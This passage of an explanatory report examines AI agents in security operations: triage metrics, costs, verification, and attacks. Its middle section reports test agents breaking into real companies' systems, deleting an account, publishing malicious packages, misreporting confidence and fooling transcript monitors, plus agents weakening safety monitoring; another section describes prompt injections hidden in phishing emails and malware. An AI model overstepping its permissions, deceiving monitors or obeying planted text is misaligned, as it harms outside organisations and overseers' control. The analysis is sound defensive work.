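The third possibility is that analysts closed incidents too hastily. The study did not measure whether they reached the right answer, and a SOC could shorten its times by closing incidents without reading them. The measured time also starts only when an analyst opens the incident, so it excludes the hours an alert may spend in the queue while an intruder is active.

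Average resolution time is an even worse measure for agents. If an agent closed all 180 harmless alerts in the example, the analysts' average would rise to an hour, even though their total work would fall by 15 hours a day. Total analyst hours would be a better measure, as long as someone also counted missed attacks.

Surveys have the same weaknesses and also rely on memory. Kohgadai reports that 72% of teams running AI in their SOC cut investigation time by at least a quarter. About 100 of the 250 respondents (40%) were running it, so the figure is based on about 72 people's estimates.

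### An agent that closes emails by itself

The more than 23,000 employees of St. Luke's University Health Network can report suspicious emails to its security team. Microsoft's triage agent reads each reported email, classifies it as phishing or not, explains why, and closes the false alarms. Krista Arndt, the network's associate chief information security officer, credits the agent with saving nearly 200 hours a month by closing thousands of alerts. Microsoft (2026) later put the saving at more than 200 hours.

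The 200-hour figure is plausible. It is slightly more than one full-time analyst works in a month, and if "thousands" of alerts means 3,000, it works out to four minutes saved per alert. St. Luke's staff also grew confident in the agent's accuracy and stopped double-checking every incident, but the customer story includes no error rate, so readers can't tell whether that confidence was justified.

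Microsoft's phishing trial gives some idea of the possible error rate. Bono writes that the agent's precision and recall were about 80% in the company's internal measurements, and that about 12% of a random sample of reported emails were malicious. Out of 1,000 reported emails, such an agent would catch 96 of the 120 malicious ones. It would close the other 24 along with 856 harmless ones, so about 97% of its closures would be correct. A team that rechecked 30 closures would find no mistakes 44% of the time, and could easily come to trust the agent even though it misses a fifth of malicious emails.

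Still, analysts working without AI in Bono's trial caught only 79% of malicious emails, so the agent would do about as well. The trial also tested an early version of the agent, and Bono expected later versions to be more accurate. St. Luke's may well have gained an analyst's worth of time without becoming less safe, but it would need to measure its own missed attacks to know.

The product's dashboard may not help with that. According to Microsoft, it shows the number of incidents handled, the average time to triage and the split between false and true positives. If the split is based on the agent's own verdicts, the 24 wrongly closed emails would appear as handled false positives.

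Microsoft also overstated the trial's main result in its marketing. Bono found that analysts with the agent caught 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, which Microsoft shortened to "6.5X more malicious alerts" when it announced the agent's general release. Analysts without the agent already caught 79% of the malicious emails, so no tool could have caught 6.5 times as many in total.

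Other customers are moving more slowly. Auckland Transport in New Zealand uses Copilot to help its analysts with alerts and, according to Microsoft, has only begun exploring the phishing agent and other agents.

### Alerts that AI tools set off

A company's use of AI outside the SOC can add to the SOC's work. Fishbein reports that alerts related to AI rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. Ordinary use of AI tools sets off these alerts, mostly when developers' coding agents open network connections or read stored passwords. At several companies, installing the desktop version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, triggered a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected".

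The increase started from a very low level. About 73,000 of the 16.9 million alerts that Fishbein reviewed, or 0.43%, were AI-related. According to Kohgadai, the median organisation gets roughly 100 alerts a day. At Intezer's average rate of 0.43%, about three a week would be AI-related. About 0.02% of the AI-related alerts, or some 15, were real attacks, and none came from an organisation's own agents. Another 5.8% showed a real risk without an attacker, such as a coding agent running with its permission prompts turned off.

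Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without a person seeing them, escalated 5.4% and flagged the rest for follow-up. It rated 79.8% benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, despite rating them suspicious or malicious. Closing them may have been right, because the ratings were often wrong. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts, and it fired because a coding agent was setting up its workspace.

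Intezer supplied the customers and the platform and judged which alerts were noise, and it benefits if companies think they have too many alerts. But Fishbein's first recommendation is to adjust the old detection rules that misclassify coding agents' activity, which a SOC can do without buying an AI agent.

### A threat intelligence agent, step by step

Palo Alto Networks built its agent to check quickly whether Cortex XDR, the company's product for monitoring customers' machines, detects a new attack technique. Such a technique might be code, posted on the software-sharing site GitHub, that switches off the monitoring on a laptop.

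1. The agent finds the code while scanning GitHub. It also checks official lists of software flaws and searches the web for security news.
2. Software strips away web formatting and irrelevant text and converts what remains into a standard format.
3. A language model extracts the technique, judges how serious it is and looks for signs of who is behind it. It has to answer in a fixed structure.
4. The agent compares the result with a database of everything it has already processed. If three blogs describe the same technique, it merges them into one entry.
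5. It writes a report and sends it to the company's researchers, daily through the messaging service Slack, with longer reports each month.
6. The researchers test whether Cortex XDR detects the technique and close any gap.

A person first checks the result at step 6, which is late but probably acceptable, since the agent can't change the product. If the model's analysis of the code is wrong, a researcher wastes some time before finding the error. Omissions are harder to catch. If the model rates a serious technique as minor, or merges two different techniques, the report will be missing something that no reader knows to look for. The researchers could test for this by comparing a month of reports with what they find by reading the same sources themselves.

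The steps follow a set order, as in a playbook, which makes the agent easier to check and should make its running cost easier to predict.

### What an agent costs to run

Flashpoint's respondents named unpredictable cost as one of the barriers. Language model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a typical word. An agent generally sends the model its whole investigation so far each time it chooses the next step, so the customer pays for the first search result again at every later step.

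Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model costs $5 per million tokens read. The agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and evidence, and each step adds 3,000. Over k steps, the model reads:

5,000k + 3,000 × k(k − 1)/2 tokens

A four-step investigation uses 38,000 tokens and costs $0.19. A 20-step investigation uses 670,000 tokens and costs $3.35, nearly 18 times as much for five times the steps. The example excludes the charge for text the model writes, and discounts for repeated text would reduce the difference.

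| Share of 1,000 daily alerts that need 20 steps | Daily bill |
|---|---|
| None | $190 |
| 5% | $348 |
| 20% | $822 |

The bill can therefore more than quadruple even if the number of alerts stays the same. Costs would tend to jump during an attack, or when a software update produces alerts the agent hasn't seen before. Limiting every investigation to four steps would cap costs but cut short the cases that most need thorough investigation.

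Even the long investigation costs far less than the $20 assumed earlier for an analyst's check. If a person still reviews every verdict, though, the organisation pays for both. At $60 an hour, St. Luke's saving of 200 hours a month would be worth $12,000, but the customer story doesn't include what the hospital network pays for the agent, so the net benefit is unknown.

### Repairs that a machine can check

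One defensive job for agents is finding and fixing software flaws. Engineers can read and test each proposed fix before it takes effect, and reject it without harming the running system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, used a Claude model to examine some of the company's own software. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes.

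A mathematical proof allows a much stricter check. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

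The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can only sample the possible inputs, because a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned what each test was looking for into a precise statement, for example that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified it. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in the libraries.

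This arrangement requires very little trust in Claude. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so it is much easier to examine than the model. Anthropic, which sells Claude, is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so outsiders can run the checker on them instead of trusting the company.

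The remaining risk is that the statement being proved is incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor, which most servers don't use. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified file-compression program and finding a memory error in the software it ran on, which the proof didn't cover.

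The checker also tests only whether the program crashes, so a careless repair could remove a useful feature and still pass. Where Claude changed code to fix a bug, somebody should still review the change and run the library's ordinary tests.

Live containment has no equivalent of the checker, because no program can prove from the logs who has the accountant's password. Waiting for an analyst to find out can be harmful, whereas a rejected proof wastes only computing time. A proof about a software library also would not stop a thief from logging in with her password.

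## Reported cases of agents that erred, overstepped or were deceived

Flashpoint's respondents listed wrong decisions and how much control an agent should have among their reasons for caution. Reports in 2026 described agents that made wrong decisions or overstepped, and attackers who tried to plant misleading text where AI tools would read it. Few of these cases involved an agent doing defensive work, and agents that testers had told to attack carried out the most serious break-ins.

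### Invented evidence

*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes a weekend project to build a threat intelligence team out of six AI agents. The agents' report named attacker groups that appeared nowhere in the material they had collected. Intelligence analysts use methods called structured analytical techniques to reduce the effect of bias when they work out who carried out an attack. Giving this job to agents is appealing because people need training to use the methods and have to apply them as a group, which takes a long time.

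The task was defensive, but the system was home-made, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. The report probably did no harm, since it was an experiment. In a company, a wrong name could send analysts looking for the methods of a group that was never involved. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the report with the collected material, which is much of the work the agents were meant to save.

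A name that is missing from the material may still be correct, because the model may have learned in training, for example, that a certain group favours a certain tool. But a reader can't tell such knowledge from invention. When several agents work in sequence, a later agent may also treat an earlier one's guess as a finding, which makes the final report seem better supported than it is.

The usual remedy is to make the agent link each claim to its source. A simple program could then check whether the group's name appears in the linked document. The program would need a list of aliases, because security companies often give the same group different names. This check would have caught the error in Dimyanoglu's experiment, but it would not catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a real source, such as GPT-5's mistake about Microsoft's bulletins in the tests by Meng and colleagues.

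The evidence that links reduce the number of invented facts is indirect. The remedies Meng and colleagues tried worked well against outdated information, but they did not include links, and outdated facts are a different problem from invented ones.

### Test agents that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. They also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

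| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then could not quit | Took control of an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
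| Claude Mythos 5 | Found credentials that gave it a route to the internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

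Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three of the four incidents within two days. Anthropic did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The most serious harm Anthropic identified was access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

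In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, describing them as a containment failure in which long-established security basics still determine the outcome.

By September, Anthropic also blamed the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, even while it looked for a phone number and money to register an email account. When researchers showed each step's output separately to fresh copies of the same model, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for it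 to take part.

Mythos 5's stated confidence was unreliable too. Researchers paused a replay and asked the model for the probability that the target was real. It gave 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

Both explanations seem right. Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it wouldn't help with agents that need access to live systems, and an agent needs that access to contain attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

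These agents were instructed to attack, not defend, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the cases show that an agent with an impossible task may look for another way to finish it, and that could happen in a SOC. For example, if an agent had to disconnect an infected machine that didn't respond, it might use an administrator's password it found in the logs.

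OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, so agents have exceeded their authority at more than one company, and not only in simulated attacks.

### Limits that the agent cannot argue with

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic replayed the incidents from points close to the harmful actions and changed what the model saw. The table gives the share of replays in which the model did not take the harmful action.

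| Change | Model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next step | Mythos 5 | 0% | 90% |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | Mythos 5 | 0% | 40% |
| Notice on the real company's system that access is not permitted | Opus 4.7 | 31% | 77% |
| Operator's message forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | 31% | 100% |
| Permission to abandon a task that the environment has made impossible | Internal research model | Not reported | 100% within four steps of losing its target |

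The reminder lost more than half its effect within three steps. A SOC agent may take dozens of steps, so a list of permitted machines at the top of its instructions could well lose its effect in the same way. Permissions enforced by the network stay in force however many steps the agent takes. If the agent's account has no right to disable users, the agent can't disable them, whatever its reasoning.

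This makes narrow permissions the strongest remedy for an agent that oversteps, though the case for them is based more on reasoning than on trials. The permissions also have to be set correctly. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the test machines had no internet access, and trying once to open an outside website from each machine could have shown otherwise. A SOC should try the forbidden actions from the agent's account before relying on the limits. It should also keep passwords out of the logs the agent reads, because Mythos 5 got out with credentials it had found during the exercise.

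Letting an agent give up is easy and seems to help. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so was broken. A SOC agent could have a similar command that passes the case to an analyst.

Another simple check is to ask the agent who authorised an action. Opus 4.7 said it had permission in 75% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not. Some of those answers may reflect a tendency to agree with whoever is asking, so the check also needs testing on actions that were authorised.

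Automated monitors had mixed results. The one that screens actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Human and automated supervisors may therefore do better if they judge an agent's actions before reading its reasoning. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, catch these incidents reliably. It designed them for this kind of failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

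Anthropic could reconstruct each incident step by step because it had full logs. The Palo Alto Networks survey found that many organisations can't do this for their own agents. But the logs of the January break-in went unread for about seven months, and logs limit the damage only if a person or program reads them soon enough to intervene.

### Text that attackers write for AI tools

A defensive agent has to read text that attackers control, such as phishing emails, text inside malware files, and the usernames that logs record from login attempts. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and may follow a sentence in the evidence as if its operator had written it.

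Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security work makes it easier for an attacker to get text to an AI agent. To reach an ordinary office AI assistant, an attacker has to get text into a document that somebody will later open. A SOC routinely records hostile traffic, so an attacker can deliver the text in the attack itself.

The possible harm grows with the agent's authority, from a misleading report to locking out the administrators who would otherwise respond.

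Attackers are already trying prompt injection on AI tools outside the SOC. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October. The emails looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. Hidden text in the same emails addressed the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox, and could make it present the message as legitimate or urgent. Detecting attacks was not part of that assistant's task. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article gives no count of victims. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had described prompts hidden in emails more than a year earlier.

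Other cases involved attempts to deceive defenders' own tools. In June 2025 somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded an unfinished malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that the program contained text intended to make an AI analyst declare it harmless. The researchers tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis.

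A year later such text was part of larger campaigns. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reports 23 newly found malicious items in the main public library of Python software, in addition to 37 found earlier, and describes samples containing text aimed at AI-assisted security tools. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) covers spyware whose opening text could make a poorly designed AI scanner refuse to analyze the file or reach a verdict before reading the harmful code. Conventional detection rules still work on such files, which is a good reason to keep using them alongside an agent.

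Attackers can also mislead AI without giving it instructions. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports Barracuda's finding that attackers got emails past both traditional and AI-based filters by padding them with hidden, harmless text. Unlike the June 2025 program, these emails succeeded, though against filters rather than agents.

False reports can also deceive threat intelligence agents. An agent like the one at Palo Alto Networks reads public websites, where anyone can post an invented account of an attack. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025) notes that such fake intelligence has circulated, but that organisations rarely disclose confirmed cases of attackers poisoning their intelligence systems.

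### Separating evidence from instructions

The usual defence against prompt injection is to mark outside text as data and tell the model never to obey it. Software can also remove hidden or suspicious text first, or restrict the model to a few fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang tested these measures with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, by adding misleading text to synthetic attack logs. With no defence, the added text misled the model 26.6% of the time on average. Marking it as data reduced this to 17.3%, and combining marking with fixed answers, the strongest defence, reduced it to 11.8%.

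Without a defence, the added text succeeded in 38% of summaries, compared with 21% of decisions about whether an entry was malicious. The affected summaries seldom described the attack as harmless outright. More often they omitted it or played it down, so a check for wrong verdicts alone would miss most of these failures. This matters because many teams consider summarising the safest task to give an AI.

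Newer models may resist better. But the averages include kinds of text that almost never worked, and a real attacker would choose the kind that works best. Pandey and Bhujang expect agents that use tools to be more exposed, but didn't test them.

A remaining 11.8% success rate matters more if the attacker needs to fool the agent only once. If an intrusion leaves three traces and the agent judges each separately, the attacker has to hide all three, which would work about once in 600 attempts. If one success is enough, for instance to get a harmful action approved, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 71% of the time. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, which is unlikely in practice because text that fools a model once will probably fool it again.

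A SOC should therefore assume that some planted text will get through, and should limit what a deceived agent can do. Barracuda recommends several layers of defence, including human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. A SOC could likewise require approval before an agent disables an administrator's account. Marking text as data does little against a false report, since the agent is supposed to use the facts in it. Checking for a second source would help more, provided it hasn't copied the first.

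### The uses that nobody reports

Reported failures can't show how often agents fail, because few people publish accounts of agents working as intended. Dimyanoglu's experiment is one report from one system. Barracuda's count of a million emails that evaded filters doesn't include the number the filters stopped.

Anthropic gave unusually good figures for how many runs it reviewed, but the rate of incidents still varies widely depending on which runs are counted. Its first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Adding the January run and counting all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search gives about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic also recreated the circumstances with an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action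 in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. The 82% figure is probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The rate that matters to a defender lies somewhere between these extremes and depends on how often an agent is given an impossible task or unclear limits. The number of failures is also uncertain, because the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins, and a company that did notice one might not report it. A SOC could get a better figure for its own agent by logging every run and having an analyst review a random sample as well as the runs that went wrong.

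## How attackers use AI and whether waiting is costly

The main argument against caution is that attackers already have AI agents, which work around the clock and faster than people can respond. If that is right, a team that spends a year testing its own agent is badly exposed for that year.

### The case for hurrying

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, Unit 42, describes a 2026 ransomware attack in which AI agents worked through a company's network in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. A 10-hour attack can start after security analysts go home and finish before they return, whereas a two-week attack gives them ten working days to notice it. Rubin of Unit 42 told CyberScoop that existing defences were not necessarily built for attacks this fast.

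Agents also make attacks cheap. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. At that price, attackers can afford to target companies that weren't worth attacking by hand.

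The people who respond to break-ins are overloaded. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now take teams of five to 20, according to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026). *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Israeli response firm Sygnia reached full capacity on 29 October. By December, Unit 42's caseload had quadrupled and a venture capital firm had failed to find a response team after a breach, according to *AI-Driven Incidents Add Pressure as Companies Prepare for Post-Quantum Security* (EconoTimes, 2026). Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin told Sabin that the number of people needed for defence was becoming "entirely untenable". If companies can't hire enough analysts or count on outside help, they have an obvious reason to consider agents.

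### The case that "machine speed" is marketing

MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects this argument in *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026). He thinks attackers' speed doesn't come from AI and that defenders don't need AI to stop them.

Attacks that use ordinary code have run at machine speed for decades. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

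Ransomware gangs still work largely by hand to get from the first hacked machine to accounts that control the whole network. MalwareTech believes a simple script could do this on most networks, and that gangs haven't written one because they already succeed without it. They can also rent tools from other criminals for less than it would cost to build them with AI.

He accuses vendors and the press of exaggeration. News sites spent weeks covering PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

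He also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. MalwareTech estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

Anthropic's chief executive has predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes another sceptic, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police. Martin may well be right, but a SOC could face faster attacks long before anything so drastic happened.

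### What criminals talk about

In March 2026, Flashpoint (2026) reported in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* that AI-related discussions among criminals had risen 1,500% in a month, from 362,000 in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December. The percentage matches these counts, but criminals are unlikely to have changed how they work that much in one month. Automated advertising posted in many channels or a change in what Flashpoint collects could produce such a jump.

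Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* says Flashpoint tracked more than 1.5 billion AI discussions, apparently during 2025, and that activity peaked in December at about 6 million. Twelve months at that peak would total only 72 million, so the report's two figures must count different things, or one is wrong.

Ian Gray, Flashpoint's vice president of intelligence, gave a more cautious assessment than the one in the announcement. He told Help Net Security that the surge was a meaningful signal even if operational use was not yet widespread. He said criminals were struggling to make their systems reliable and to connect tools that weren't designed to work together.

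By August, Flashpoint (2026) had concluded that AI-driven attacks had moved from experimentation to operational deployment. Its midyear edition counted more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in six months, or about 3.7 million a month. That is nearly 40% fewer than in December, if Flashpoint counted them the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports Flashpoint's explanation that criminals now run their own models on private servers, where outsiders can't easily see them. This is plausible, but if it is true, the number of posts is a poor measure of use, because either a rise or a fall could mean growing adoption.

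Flashpoint's other figures don't show an obvious turning point either. The number of ransomware victims rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but attacks had already risen 53% in 2025, before the wide use of AI that Gray was waiting for. The share of newly disclosed software flaws with public exploit code (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) fell from 33% in 2025 to 19% in early 2026. Some of that fall may be only because the 2026 flaws were newer, since exploit code can appear months after a flaw is disclosed.

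The best sign of automation is a 69% fall in the price of access to a hacked organisation, to $439. Flashpoint credits automated tools, though these don't necessarily use AI. Supply had also grown, as password-stealing software infected 7.4 million machines in six months, compared with 11.1 million in all of 2025.

### What AI and people did in known attacks

Investigated attacks are much better evidence than forum posts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The table compares that campaign with three from 2026, including one that IT Brew covered.

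| Attack | What people did | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Chose about 30 targets and approved the main steps | An estimated 80% to 90% of the work | A small number of break-ins |
| Ransomware attack on one company (Unit 42) | Set objectives, made the important decisions and negotiated | Mapped the network, collected passwords and took over administrator accounts | Deep access in under 10 hours |
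| More than 1,200 websites (Forlini) | Started the agents and paid for the models | Attempted the break-ins | About 100 companies breached |
| More than 460 targets (IT Brew) | Did part of the work by hand | Listed targets, looked up known flaws and launched attacks | Three confirmed break-ins |

The two mass campaigns had success rates of about 8% and 0.7%, although investigators may have missed some break-ins in the second. Agents fail often, but their owners lose little from each failure.

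Calling these attacks autonomous can mislead, because people often made the important decisions themselves even when agents did nearly all the work, much as cautious defenders do. Unit 42 also found an agent that managed an extortion operation from start to finish, but did not consider it fully autonomous.

The attack methods were mostly familiar. Unit 42 found no previously unknown flaw behind the 10-hour attack, and *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) argues that agents only need to run existing methods faster. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Existing detection rules should therefore catch much of what agents do, but this only helps if somebody acts on the alerts in time.

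It's harder to say how common these attacks are. Miessler (2026) built a public ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, and describes it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. The ledger listed 289 reported cases between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) has no semi-autonomous or fully autonomous cases from 2024, compared with 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026.

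That is a steep rise, but the ledger counts published reports, and only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. MalwareTech's complaint about headlines applies here, since attacks that involve AI are more likely to be written up. Flashpoint counted 6,256 ransomware victims in half a year, more than 20 times the number of cases in the whole ledger. But the ledger probably misses many cases, because most victims can't tell whether an intruder used AI.

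The security company SOCRadar found seven accidentally exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, which give a rare view of what attackers do in private. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 builds of file-encrypting software. The Gentlemen is among the five most active groups in Flashpoint's midyear figures, so this use of AI isn't limited to fringe groups. But asking a chatbot for help is very different from having an agent carry out an attack, and seven servers are too few to show how typical their owners are.

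### How much of the speed comes from AI

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first hacked machine to another machine or a more powerful account. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. MalwareTech notes that the average has been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. AI can't have started that decline, though it may have helped to continue it. CrowdStrike also reports an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, but without a starting level, we can't tell how common these attacks are. If such attackers had been behind 1% of attacks, they would now be behind about 2%.

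Data theft has become faster too. The average time from break-in to theft in Unit 42's cases fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, according to Alam Rakamy's *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*. A later Unit 42 report, summarised in Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), describes a drop from five hours to about 72 minutes and suggests that AI may be contributing. Five hours is far below the two-day average, so the later report probably uses a different measure, and the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

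Unit 42 also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage. The attack reached data theft in 25 minutes, which Unit 42 called a 100-fold increase in speed over the two-day average for real attacks. That average includes many slow attacks. In one in five real cases, attackers stole data in less than an hour, so the simulation was at most 2.4 times as fast as those.

The 10-hour attack was slower than the 72-minute figure but much broader. Its agents used over 50 techniques and left several ways back in. AI's clearest contribution in that case was to let one attacker do the work of several teams at once, which affects how much a victim loses overnight more than what happens in the first few minutes.

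Attackers also exploited two flaws, Citrix Bleed 2 and React2Shell, on a large scale within hours of discovery, according to Help Net Security. These are extreme cases. Flashpoint confirmed exploitation of only 466 of the 44,509 flaws disclosed in 2025, or about 1%, and the typical time to exploitation for those 466 would be more useful than the fastest times.

AI has a clearer role in finding flaws. In October 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that the fix came out more than six hours early. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so website owners had to install it quickly. Lewis's team then spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

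Some of that October's overload therefore came from checking threats that turned out to be empty, and some was seasonal, as ransomware gangs had returned from a summer lull. The crisis among response firms is real, but it doesn't show how many attacks AI carried out.

### Which objections hold up

MalwareTech is right that a language model is slower than a worm, which can only repeat what its author wrote. The agents in Unit 42's case read the result of each step and changed their plans, so it is fairer to compare them with the person who would otherwise make those decisions, and they were much faster than a person.

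Defensive agents aren't too slow either. MalwareTech estimates that a model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to triage attack data as long as his article. He appears to base this on how fast models write, but they read much faster. Tsegai and colleagues' agent took 13 seconds per alert, while the average breakout time is 29 minutes.

His cost argument now looks weaker for simple attacks. Breaches in the campaign that began on 25 September cost $50 each. Breaking into a website is far easier than taking over a whole network, so this doesn't refute his estimate of $8,000 or more, but it does show that criminals can use agents cheaply on easy targets. Ten attempts are also too few to establish how good Mythos Preview was. By the Wilson method, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. Anthropic has also released stronger models since.

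He describes AI-automated attacks as extremely rare, and the 79 known cases in 2026 are few compared with thousands of ransomware victims. But the attacks continued after his article, and defenders can no longer treat them as hypothetical. In October, The Hacker News reported on three more campaigns in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), and an agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for 48 hours. OpenCode said the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users.

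His most useful objection is that instant triage doesn't help if an organisation needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder who needs 29 to spread. In many companies the SOC can't disconnect a machine itself and has to wait for other departments to agree. An agent that only investigates would speed up investigation, which may already be the fastest part of the process.

### Whether faster attacks call for agents

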